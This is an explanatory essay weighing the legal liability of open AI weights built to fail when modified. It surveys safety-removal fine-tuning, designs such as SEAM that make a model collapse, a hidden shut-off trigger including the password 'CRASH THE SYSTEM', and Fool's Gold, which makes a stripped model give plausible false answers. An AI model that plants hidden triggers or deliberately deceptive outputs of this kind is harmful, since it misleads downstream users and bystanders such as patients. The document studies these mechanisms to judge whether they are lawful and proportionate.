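# Liability and proportionality for AI weights built to fail when modified

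## Why anyone builds weights that fail when modified, and who can be hurt

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, which determine what the model can do and what it refuses to do. Some companies keep the file on their own servers, while others publish it, and anyone who downloads it can run, study or change the model. Since 2022 researchers have been designing weights that work normally as published but get worse, stop working or give wrong answers after a change the provider does not want. Protective degradation here means any such behaviour. Collapse is the bluntest form, in which the modified model loses its general abilities and outputs nonsense. In falsification, the model still answers fluently, but its answers are wrong by design.

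Providers want weights that fail when modified because they want to stop people from turning a published model into a weapon or a rival's product. But the mechanism responds to a change in the weights regardless of who makes it or why. No court appears to have ruled on such weights, so people have to judge whether a design is lawful from older cases about traps, software and defective goods, often by analogy.

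### What a provider gives up by publishing

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Such models are often called "open source", though most releases leave out the training data and the training code. The weights alone are enough for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on new data to change what it does. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, and much of the value of open weights comes from it. Tse and colleagues mention fine-tuning for small languages, regional needs and specialised professional tasks that the original developer might never address.

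The same freedom allows safety removal, meaning any change to the weights that strips out a model's refusals or other safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this. But they don't need the skill, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A model made by modifying another is called a derivative. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report thousands of derivatives of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

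A developer also cannot take back weights it has published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The provider of an open model cannot see who uses it or cut anyone off. The provider still has the licence, but Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that a licence provides legal protection but no technical enforcement.

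### Self-destructing models

The proposal to build enforcement into the weights came from a Stanford group, which first circulated it in November 2022. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) begins with how other tools fail. Meta vetted applicants for its Llama model, but the weights leaked onto BitTorrent. Licences restrain only people who respect them or whom the provider can identify and sue, and those people may be in a country that does not enforce such terms. If weights should be expected to leak eventually, the last layer of defence has to be in the weights.

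They called the task this sets "task blocking". The provider wants a model that stays useful for desired tasks and is so costly to adapt to a harmful one that the adversary might as well start from nothing. One can measure the adversary's head start directly:

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{data}(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\big)$$

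Here $\theta$ stands for the published weights, $\theta^{r}$ for random ones, $D_n$ for $n$ examples of the harmful task, $\mathcal{F}$ for the adaptation methods the adversary has the resources to try, and $\mathcal{M}$ for the score. The first term is the best result the adversary can reach from the published model, and the second is the best result from a model with random weights. For an ideal self-destructing model, the difference, averaged over different values of $n$, is zero or less. Henderson and colleagues defined but did not test a parallel measure, which counts the computing power that the published model saves the adversary.

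Their method simulates the attack during training. In an inner loop, a simulated adversary fine-tunes the model for the blocked task. An outer loop then adjusts the starting weights so that this fine-tuning works poorly while the model still does well on the permitted task. The small experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a set of professional biographies with the pronouns neutralised. The permitted task was recognising a person's profession, and the blocked task was recognising their gender. After 50,000 steps of this training, an adversary who could run 50 fine-tuning trials did about as well on gender as one who started with random weights. An older technique that does not simulate the fine-tuning made no apparent difference.

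The name sounds more violent than the effect. The blocked model in this experiment left the would-be misuser roughly where they would have been with no pretrained model at all, which looks more like withholding a benefit than inflicting an injury. It did not break down or produce planted falsehoods. Later designs, including SEAM and Fool's Gold, do make a modified model break down or mislead, and the difference may matter a good deal in law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, tort law generally does not protect people's interest in the continued availability of things they rely on, but it does protect them against deceit and careless injury.

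Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that their work left a lot open. The provider decides which tasks count as harmful, and its judgement may be biased. Nobody had tried the method on large models or against stronger adversaries. The experiment also didn't settle whether people could still fine-tune a blocked model for legitimate purposes, because it covered only one permitted task, which the method had already trained on. *Self-Destructing Models* lists several directions for future work, including architectural changes that "hide self-destruct triggers in the network". This is the most awkward item on the list for liability, because hiding a trigger from attackers also hides it from every honest person who modifies the model.

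Progress in making safeguards resist tampering has been modest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model permanently lose dangerous knowledge, withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make harmful fine-tuning onerous. This limits how much benefit a provider can claim. A determined attacker who knows about the mechanism will probably get past it, while a small firm that has never heard of it may not work out why its model is failing.

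### Preventing danger and protecting revenue

A developer may want to keep a model from helping with a weapon or to keep a competitor from building on it for free, and one mechanism can serve both goals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give both reasons in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*. They train only a secret subset of the weights, 70 per cent in their main experiments, then publish all the weights without saying which ones they trained. Anyone who fine-tunes the model without knowing the subset also changes the untrained weights, and gains less. On a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, full fine-tuning raised the accuracy of an ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter model from 51 to 79 per cent, but that of the protected model only from 51 to 64 per cent. All the tests in that comparison were ordinary language tasks like this one, so they measured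 how much the protection hinders people who are doing nothing wrong.

Sakamoto and colleagues, who work at Apple, openly acknowledge that their lock also makes training more expensive for people with harmless purposes. It replaces parts of the network with equivalents that run at close to normal speed but are much more expensive to train. Malicious users can't avoid the extra expense by choosing different data, whereas a mechanism tuned to particular harmful topics covers only the topics its designers thought of. This is a serious argument for a broad lock, though it is easier to accept when the lock makes training more expensive than when it ruins the result.

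Other work is openly commercial. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) describes MergeGuard, which protects intellectual property by making a model collapse when someone merges its weights with another model's without permission. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers a person who adapts a model to produce illegal content while claiming to serve the original, which exposes the original builder to reputational or legal damage. Preventing this protects both the public and the builder's reputation.

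Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, separate the two aims more carefully than most. They describe a model whose output degrades on any query the owner has not authorised. They call it "monetizable" to the extent that it earns the owner money, and "loyal" to the extent that it enforces the owner's policies, including safety policies. They argue that payment can be enforced by penalties after the event, but that harmful output has to be stopped before it occurs.

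A court would probably accept a distinction between safety and commercial aims, because money can compensate for an unpaid licence fee but not for a death. *Self-Help* (Brandon, Cooper et al., 1984) found that most American courts never accept deadly force as reasonable for protecting property alone, even when nothing milder would work, though they may accept it when a person is also under attack. This is only an analogy, since a corrupted model is not a gun, but it suggests that a safety aim can justify more than a commercial one. The provider's label should not decide which aim a mechanism serves, because one that reacts to every unauthorised change works as a commercial lock even if the provider calls it a safety measure.

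### The five parties

In a hypothetical case, a provider publishes a model that gives subtly wrong answers once its safeguards weaken. A software firm fine-tunes it on discharge notes in Welsh, as the licence allows, and sells the product to a hospital. A nurse relies on it for a dose, and a patient gets the wrong one.

The first party is the provider, which has an investment and a reputation to protect and is the only one that knows for certain what it built into the weights. Its intended target is the person who removes safeguards, who does not appear in this story. That person is not necessarily a criminal. Safety testers do the same things to the weights as attackers do, because Tse and colleagues treat evaluation under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release.

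The software firm is a legitimate fine-tuner, meaning a person or firm that modifies a model for a lawful purpose within its licence. Tse and colleagues also report that benign, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safeguards without anyone intending it. A mechanism that reacts to weakened safeguards could therefore activate in response to the firm's harmless work. This is a false trigger, meaning protective degradation set off by a legitimate change.

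The nurse and the hospital are downstream users, meaning they rely on a derivative or on a product built with it. They may not know which model is underneath. Casper and colleagues describe how open models are modified and redistributed in many stages, often across borders, and how accountability becomes harder to establish as the chain gets longer.

The patient is a bystander, someone who never touched the model or agreed to anything. The strongest reason for building the mechanism is to protect bystanders from being killed by a weapon made with a stripped model, but the mechanism can also hurt them if it leads to a wrong dose.

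### The legal terms

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue the wrongdoer, usually for money. The duty does not depend on any earlier agreement, so a patient who never saw the licence may still have a claim. Garton, in *What is a Tort?*, sorts torts into three kinds. An intentional tort is a wrong done on purpose, such as hitting someone. Negligence is careless injury, judged by what a reasonable person would have done. Doing one's best is no defence. In the leading case, a farmer tried to stop his hayrick from catching fire, made things worse, and had to pay for his neighbour's cottages. Strict liability requires neither intention nor carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as resting on a duty not to injure "full stop", which covers blasting with dynamite. Garton's example is the sale of defective products.

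A privilege is the law's permission, under certain conditions, to do what would otherwise be a tort, as in self-defence. Self-help means enforcing one's own rights without going to court, and it is lawful only within the limits of a privilege. For the defence of property, Brandon and colleagues list the usual limits: an imminent threat, normally a warning first, and no more force than the situation reasonably requires. Those limits depend on someone being there to judge the situation. A mechanical trap harms an intruder automatically, with nobody present, as the spring gun did in *Katko v. Briney*, and self-disabling weights resemble it in that respect. The law is unsettled even for older technology. Marinotti (2024), in *The Private Law of Self-Help*, argues that American law has no coherent framework for self-help and that automated measures on a corporate scale have made the gap more damaging.

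Proportionality requires that a protective measure do no more harm than its purpose justifies. *Proportionality in Private Law* (Bauer, 2023) sets out the four-part test that constitutional courts use. The measure must serve a legitimate end, be capable of achieving it, be necessary because nothing less harmful would do, and bring a benefit that outweighs the harm to the rights it infringes. Whether a mechanism can achieve its end and whether it is necessary are largely questions of fact, which experiments can help answer, but the final weighing is a value judgement. The test was made for governments and applies to a company's weights only by analogy, though Bauer notes that courts in private law already assess whether an act of self-defence was proportionate to the attack.

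### The order in which to judge a design

1. Establish what the weights do: which changes set the mechanism off, and whether the modified model collapses, falsifies or merely becomes expensive to train.
2. Estimate how often it catches the wrong person, and how badly that person fares.
3. Test the design against the law: mechanical traps, disabling code and self-help by software sellers, defective products, and the care that a provider owes to fine-tuners and downstream users.
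4. Check what the provider disclosed, since a warning bears on contract, on deception and on whether anyone could have avoided the harm.
5. Set the proportionality limit.

The facts come first because the legal tests depend on them. A model that outputs obvious nonsense leads to different claims, by different people, than one that outputs a plausible but wrong dose. Proportionality comes last because it requires an estimate of the harm, and because even a large safety benefit may not make a design lawful if a statute or settled rule already forbids it.

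## Find out what the weights do when someone modifies them

The first step in judging a design is to sort it by its effect. The dangerous capability may be missing from the start, or the modified model may collapse, shut off or give false answers.

### Absence

A provider can keep a model from helping with a weapon by never teaching it the relevant science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology, which serves both medicine and weapons, before training. Their filter first checked each document against a list of warning terms, and about 92 per cent passed without further review. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. In the stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

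The resulting models, which had 6.9 billion weights, withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, or 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

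A model trained on filtered data has no mechanism that reacts to modification. Someone who fine-tunes it on harmless material gets ordinary fine-tuning, and someone who trains it on weapons biology makes slow progress. Filtering isn't protective degradation, but it belongs in the comparison because a provider who builds weights to fail when modified may have to explain why leaving the dangerous knowledge out would not have been enough. One good answer is that filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. Another is that it doesn't suit every danger. Casper and colleagues take the studies so far to suggest that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

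Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter text from an unwanted field out of the training data and also train the model against it. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting such text. They use medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous field because even small models learn enough of it to measure. They remove the most medical fifth of the training text and use the most medical twentieth for the steps that worsen the model's predictions.

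They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match one trained on all the data. A model of about a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering plus suppression, or about 20 times as many. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model they trained. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01 per cent of the model's original training tokens, and every method in the comparison failed within the budget. Some of the effect also spilled over into biology, the nearest field they wanted to keep.

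A person who wants to restore the missing field has to pay for more training but loses nothing else. The lock that Sakamoto and colleagues built at Apple is similar, but it makes all training more expensive, not just training in one field.

### Collapse

SEAM is a method for making a model wreck itself under harmful training. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes it in enough detail to show what causes the damage.

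Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text it should produce. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights the opposite way.

SEAM starts with 4,000 harmful questions paired with harmful answers, and 4,000 ordinary questions paired with ordinary answers. Each collection has its own gradient at the current weights $\theta$. Call the harmful one $g_a$ and the ordinary one $g_b$. The "self-destructive" term is the cosine of the angle between them:

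$$\mathcal{L}_{sd}(\theta)=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

The provider trains the model to push this number down towards −1, at which point the two gradients face in opposite directions.

Now suppose someone downloads the model and trains it on harmful examples. Each step moves the weights by $-\eta g_a$, where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, the loss on ordinary text, $\ell_b$, becomes

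$$\ell_b(\theta-\eta g_a)\approx \ell_b(\theta)-\eta\,(g_a\cdot g_b)$$

When the gradients are opposed, $g_a\cdot g_b$ is negative, and subtracting a negative number raises the loss. So each step that improves the harmful answers damages the model's general ability. In Wang and colleagues' plots of the undefended model, the two sets of gradients overlapped, which fits the fact that harmful training normally does little damage to general ability.

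The cosine controls the direction of the damage but not its size, and a short burst of harmful training might not do enough. A second term deals with this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ul}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{adv}}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

Here $D_{adv}$ is the harmful collection, $x$ is a question from it, $y$ is the harmful answer and $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output. Because of the minus sign, reducing this term makes the model worse at giving harmful answers. Anyone who then trains the model to give those answers needs more training steps, which do more damage to the model.

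On its own, this "unlearning" would spoil the model before release. The third term, $\mathcal{L}_{up}$, is therefore the ordinary loss on the same harmful questions paired with polite refusals, which GPT-4o wrote. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the model's general ability dropped to roughly the level of guessing before anyone had attacked it. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{sd}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{up}+\mathcal{L}_{ul}$$

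with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.01$ in the main experiments. Minimising the cosine exactly would require knowing how the gradient changes with every weight, which is too much to compute for billions of weights. SEAM estimates it by nudging the weights slightly and measuring the gradients again. The whole procedure takes 500 training steps.

The provider controls how badly harmful training damages the model by setting $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.0001, harmful training that would have wrecked the default model mostly succeeded, and the model kept nearly all of its general ability. With $\beta$ at 1, the model lost about five points of general ability before anyone modified it. Without the $\mathcal{L}_{sd}$ term, harmful training hardly affected general ability, so it is hard to describe the collapse as an accident.

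Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 7B on 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates, and repeated each run 20 times. They measured general ability as the average score on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Learning rate of the harmful training | Undefended model, average score | SEAM model, average score |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful training | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| Lowest rate tested | 51.7 | 47.9 |
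| 2.5 times the lowest | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 4 times | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 5 times | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 10 times | 50.2 | 26.6 |

A score around 26 is close to guessing on some of these tests. At five times the lowest rate, the model was obviously broken and answered questions with long runs of "the", "to", "you" and punctuation marks. But at 2.5 times the lowest rate, it had already lost about eight points and still wrote fluent, well-organised refusals. "Collapse" therefore includes a middle range in which the model does noticeably worse on a test but looks fine in conversation. Slow training can also lead to this middle range. With very small updates, the average score was 45.5 after 2,500 steps, 39.2 after 12,500 and 25.7 after 50,000. Someone who stopped early and published the result would be releasing a damaged model with no obvious sign of the damage.

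The trigger is also broader than the examples the provider used. In one test, Wang and colleagues built the defence from seven categories of harmful content and then trained the model only on the other categories. The model still fell to 26.6 at the highest rate. SEAM reacts to the direction in which training moves the weights, not to a list of forbidden topics, and nobody can tell from the file exactly which training data will move them that way. Fine-tuning on four harmless tasks worked about as well as on an undefended model, but that result doesn't establish how often innocent work sets off the mechanism.

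Restoring a wrecked model proved very difficult. Wang and colleagues took one that scored 24.5 and trained it on 10,000 examples, 50 times over. They tried harmless examples, harmful ones and an even mixture. The best result was 25.8, and each attempt took about 50 times as much computing as the training that had caused the collapse. They think a full repair might take about as much computing as training a new model. Someone who still has the original download loses only the work done on the copy, because the published file is unaffected. The difficulty of repair matters much more to someone who received a derivative and doesn't know where it came from.

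Two other designs reach a similar result in different ways. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed *CTRAP* for services that fine-tune a model on data customers send in. If the fine-tuning amounts to a persistent attempt to reverse the model's safety training, the model gradually loses its basic command of language until it is useless. According to Wang and colleagues, CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and rewards the model for repeating a fixed token in the resulting state. Yi and colleagues report that the trap stays dormant during harmless fine-tuning.

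*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model in the ordinary way, without a simulated attack, on about 8,000 harmful requests paired with good answers to something else. A request about bullying a child, for example, might be paired with a note on J.K. Rowling. If someone later trains the model on harmful data, harmful answers become more likely and the answers it would otherwise have given become less likely. Because SDD has made those other answers good general writing, the model loses some of its ability to write well about anything. The paper's theorem shows only that general ability falls under some conditions in a simplified model, so the evidence for the method is mostly experimental.

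In those experiments, harmful training cut the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 45.8 to 25.8 per cent for the basic version of Llama 2 7B and from 47.0 to 29.3 for the chat version. Scores rose slightly after harmless fine-tuning. SDD also leaves a clue before anyone modifies the model, because the model answers harmful requests with irrelevant text. Chen and colleagues made a variant that states its refusal before the irrelevant text.

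MergeGuard, the commercial design that makes a model collapse when someone merges it with another, also belongs in this group. Its trigger is different, but the person who merges the model ends up with much the same result, a collapsed model.

### Built-in shut-off

A model can also stop working outright. *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* (Katz, Alon and colleagues, 2026) exploits the limit on how large a number a computer can store in a given format, which is about $3.39\times10^{38}$ for the format most of today's open models use. A calculation that exceeds this limit returns "infinity", later calculations with infinity return "not a number", and the model can no longer choose its next word.

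To make this happen only on harmful requests, Katz and colleagues ran 500 harmless and 260 harmful prompts through each model and recorded the internal activity. They looked for patterns of activity that appear with harmful prompts and are almost entirely missing with harmless ones. They then added very large weights, tuned to those patterns, to a single attention head. An attention head is a component that relates parts of a text to each other by multiplying lists of numbers called queries and keys. If $\Omega$ is the largest number the format can hold, the additions have this effect on a harmful prompt:

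$$\|q\|\approx\|k\|\approx\sqrt{\Omega},\qquad |q\cdot k|\approx\Omega$$

The query $q$ and the key $k$ each have a size of roughly $10^{19}$, which the computer can store, but their product is too large to store. On a harmless prompt the additions contribute almost nothing, and the model works as before.

This separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in the ten models tested, which ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters. What the user sees depends on the software. Often the program stops with an error message. If it always picks the most likely next token, it may instead print the same symbol over and over, as Llama 3 did with exclamation marks.

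Nobody could fine-tune the model, even though the mechanism was a defence against harmful requests and in principle someone could modify the model without setting it off. Katz and colleagues tried different hardware, batch sizes and training algorithms, and each time the calculation broke down at the first step, even when they trained only on harmless examples that never triggered the shut-off in normal use. The firm with the Welsh discharge notes would not have got as far as a faulty product, because its training run would have failed on the first day.

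The mechanism can also respond to requests that aren't dangerous. In another experiment, Katz and colleagues made a small Gemma model from Google shut off whenever a prompt contained the password "CRASH THE SYSTEM". The model otherwise worked normally. They suggested using this to prove where a model came from, but it also gives a remote kill switch to anyone who can get text into the prompt. A court would find it easier to compare this kill switch with older disputes over disabling code in software than to compare the slow decline of a SEAM model with them.

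Katz and colleagues acknowledge that people may see the hidden trigger as a backdoor. They also say that an informed user who has the weights could find and disable it fairly easily. The shut-off does not damage the rest of the model, so disabling it restores the model's normal abilities. But a user who doesn't know about the trigger may not look for it, because an error message about invalid numbers gives little reason to suspect the provider.

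### Falsification

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026), at Microsoft, assumes that safety removal will succeed and aims to make the model's answers unreliable afterwards. The paper compares this with older computer security tricks, such as planting fake documents for an intruder to steal. If many of the answers are wrong and nothing marks which ones, an attacker has to check them all, which is a heavy burden when a mistake wastes weeks of laboratory work.

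Before using false answers, Russinovich tested whether training could tie any behaviour to the modified state. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to output a fixed, harmless marker string in response to certain prompts. In one version, the model learned the marker while the training software simulated safety removal. In the other, it learned the marker with its weights in their normal state. Both versions had the same limits on how far the unmodified model could drift from its usual behaviour.

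The model trained under simulated removal produced the marker in 0.55 per cent of its responses as released and in 99.98 per cent after actual safety removal. The other model produced it in 78.31 per cent as released and 0.14 per cent after removal. These figures come from three training runs, each tested on 101 unseen prompts. The experiment is strong evidence that a provider can make a behaviour appear only when the weights have changed. However, producing a fixed string is much easier than giving a convincing wrong answer, and Russinovich does not treat this result as proof that a model can be made to give such answers.

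For the false answers, the first stage of training minimises three losses together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{seed}=\mathcal{L}_{decoy}+\mathcal{L}_{refuse}+2\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

The decoy loss applies to the model under simulated safety removal and trains it to give false answers to hazardous requests. Each decoy answer contains exactly one false critical element, such as a wrong quantity or a step out of order. The tone, length and format stay the same, and the answer includes no hedging that might reveal it as a decoy. The other two losses apply to the model as released. $\mathcal{L}_{refuse}$ preserves its refusals, and $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ penalises it for departing from the original model's choice of words on harmless prompts.

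After 300 steps of this, the model can produce decoys but still often gives usable answers. In the second stage, Russinovich attacks the current version, samples 16 answers to each training prompt and has another AI model judge them. Training then favours the answers with a fatal flaw over the usable ones. This stage can repeat for up to eight rounds. A provider using this procedure would be selecting for answers that are both wrong and hard to recognise as wrong.

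Seven of the eight models met the targets Russinovich had set in advance. After safety removal, between 51 and 90 per cent of their answers to unseen hazardous requests had a fatal flaw, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after the same kind of treatment. Stripped models make some mistakes even without the defence. Google's Gemma 4 31B had flaws in 2 per cent of its answers without the defence and 86 per cent with it, so the defence caused nearly all of its flaws. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the rate rose from 45 to 73 per cent. The model that failed, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 20 per cent against a target of 40.

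A "fatal flaw" here means the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. It doesn't mean the altered procedure is safe to try. The percentages also depend heavily on the AI judge. A human expert who had not seen the judge's verdicts confirmed about 86 per cent of the flaws it had found, but also found flaws in many answers it had passed, including answers from undefended models. Correcting for this cut the estimated effect of the defence to roughly half, so the headline figures are probably too high as a measure of what the defence adds.

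Changing the weights triggers the decoys. When Russinovich used a cleverly worded prompt to get the trained Qwen3-14B past its refusals without modifying its weights, 19 per cent of its answers were fatally flawed, about the same as the original model's 20 per cent. But the decoys also appeared after a kind of safety removal that the training had not simulated, and they extended beyond the chemical and biological topics in the training data to other harmful requests for a procedure. As with SEAM, choosing the training examples does not give the provider full control over how far the behaviour spreads.

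Almost nothing about the answers reveals the problem. Russinovich used a standard automatic grader that scores how useful an answer looks to an attacker. In 14 of 16 comparisons, it scored the defended models within 0.18 of the undefended ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with many answers already labelled right or wrong could train a detector, and someone able to inspect the model's internal activity would need fewer labels. A nurse using a product built on a derivative model has neither the labels nor that access.

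Further training repairs only part of the damage. Russinovich fine-tuned the stripped Qwen3-14B, which gave fatally flawed answers 83 per cent of the time, on correct, harmless material. That rate fell to 60 per cent after 300 steps and 42 per cent after 3,000. But the model still got only about 16 per cent of critical details right, compared with 52 per cent for an undefended model, because the training had replaced wrong details with vague ones. Giving the model correct information from outside restored more of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. When the paper was published in August 2026, Russinovich had not released any of the defended models.

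### Identifying the effect in a particular model

These experiments suggest testing a model of unknown design after several amounts of fine-tuning, because a SEAM model that has lost a sixth of its score can still sound normal. They also suggest checking whether its answers are true, since ordinary quality scores can miss falsification completely. Russinovich tested one such scoring system by falsifying 24 highly rated answers, and none of them lost any credit.

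The tester also needs an undefended copy of the same model, modified in the same way. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the defence or from the normal effects of modification, which account for more than half of the flaws with gpt-oss-20b. *Fool's Gold* works only if no undefended copy is public, because an attacker could use that copy instead. In a dispute, the provider would therefore hold the best evidence of what had caused an injury, and the injured person might need a court order to get it.

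Tests have also found that people can overcome such defences, SEAM among them, as Russinovich notes.

| Effect and designs | Trigger | What happens | Can the user reverse it? | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence (Deep Ignorance, DETER) | None, as the knowledge is missing from the start | The model learns the missing field slowly | Yes, with enough training in that field | Yes, as poor performance on the topic from the day of release |
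| Collapse (SEAM, CTRAP, SDD) | Training that moves the weights towards harmful answers | General ability declines, with SEAM ending in nonsense | Hardly at all in the SEAM tests, unless the user still has the original file | Obvious after full collapse, easy to miss before it |
| Built-in shut-off (Self-Destruct) | A harmful request, or any attempt at fine-tuning | An error message or a repeated symbol; training fails at the first step | Yes, if the user knows what to look for | The failure is obvious, but its cause is not |
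| Falsification (Fool's Gold) | Safety removal | Fluent answers to hazardous requests, many with a false critical detail | Partly; harmless training makes the answers vaguer without making them more correct | Not from reading a single answer, unless the user already knows the facts |

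## Estimate how often the wrong person is harmed

Each of these designs can hurt someone who did nothing wrong. To estimate how often this happens, a tester needs the false-trigger rate, the share of legitimate fine-tuning runs that set off the mechanism. The tester also needs to know how much damage each false trigger does and how many people rely on the resulting derivative. Published tests provide some data on the rate and the damage, but almost none on the number of people affected.

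### How to measure a false trigger

The tester compares the defended model with an undefended copy, as when identifying the effect, but this time after fine-tuning both on the same harmless data with the same settings.

The tester also has to decide in advance how large a loss counts. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a public toolkit for testing how models withstand modification, uses a threshold that would work here. A model counts as having kept its abilities if its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10 per cent of its original value. When a model's score fell further than that, its scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least 10 per cent in 79 to 89 per cent of cases. A general test like this would miss falsification, so for a design like Fool's Gold the tester also needs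 questions with known answers from the user's own field.

A handful of successful runs proves little. If the true false-trigger rate is $f$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$f_{max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Ten runs without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 per cent. To claim a rate below 1 per cent, a provider needs about 300 runs without a failure, and those runs have to resemble how people actually use the model.

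The tester should also use the exact file that people will run. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) removed particular skills from models, then tried to restore them by retraining. In the gentlest retraining they analysed, 82 per cent of the recovery disappeared when they evaluated the model in the less precise number format in which developers usually publish weights. The effect of gentle fine-tuning could therefore differ between the training software and the published derivative. In one removal run, the share of Perl programming problems the model could solve fell from 46 to 11 per cent within six training steps, so a tester who measures infrequently may miss the point at which a model fails.

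### Why harmless training can resemble safety removal

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) measures how much harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. After one pass of training on Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, three models scored between 0.20 and 0.30 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, substantially higher than before. Pruned versions of the same models scored 32 to 88 per cent lower after the same training, so a model's builder has some control over how easily harmless fine-tuning weakens its safeguards.

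*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. A simple detector built from the original model's internal activity still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every fine-tuned version, even those that complied with most harmful requests. Deliberate safety removal can leave a model in much the same condition, still encoding which requests are harmful but no longer refusing most of them, so a mechanism that reacts to lost refusals could trigger in either case.

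This doesn't prove that any existing design reacts to innocent fine-tuning. Russinovich trained Fool's Gold against one simulated kind of safety removal, and ordinary training changes the weights in other ways. But Russinovich tested harmless fine-tuning only on models that had already lost their safeguards, so Fool's Gold has no measured false-trigger rate for someone who lawfully fine-tunes the published model.

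### SEAM under ordinary fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues ran this test on SEAM, a design that makes a model collapse under harmful training, and the results were good. They fine-tuned a defended and an undefended model on seven kinds of harmless material and measured how well each learned the task.

| Harmless training | Undefended model, score | SEAM model, score |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive (SST2) | 94.0 | 94.4 |
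| Sorting news stories by topic (AGNEWS) | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| Following general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 40.4 | 43.7 |
| Exam questions in mathematics and logic | 44.7 | 43.3 |
| Exam questions in medicine and psychology | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Exam questions in law and politics | 52.8 | 53.5 |

The largest loss was 1.5 points, and the SEAM model did better on four of the seven. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless. The SEAM model's general ability rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and the share of safe prompts it refused fell from 16 to 8 per cent. It still refused 98 per cent of unsafe prompts, compared with 90 per cent for the undefended model after the same training.

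An honest developer may collect some harmful text by accident. A test of the SEAM model imitated this by mixing harmful examples into ordinary ones, in proportions up to 20 per cent. The model's general ability stayed between 50.7 and 52.6 throughout, so contamination at these levels did not cause the mechanism to disable the model.

SEAM sets the harmful and ordinary gradients against each other, so training on ordinary text should move the weights away from harmful answers, and refusals should survive that training better than they do in an undefended model. The figures of 98 and 90 per cent fit that explanation, but it is less reassuring about training on lawful material that looks like the harmful examples.

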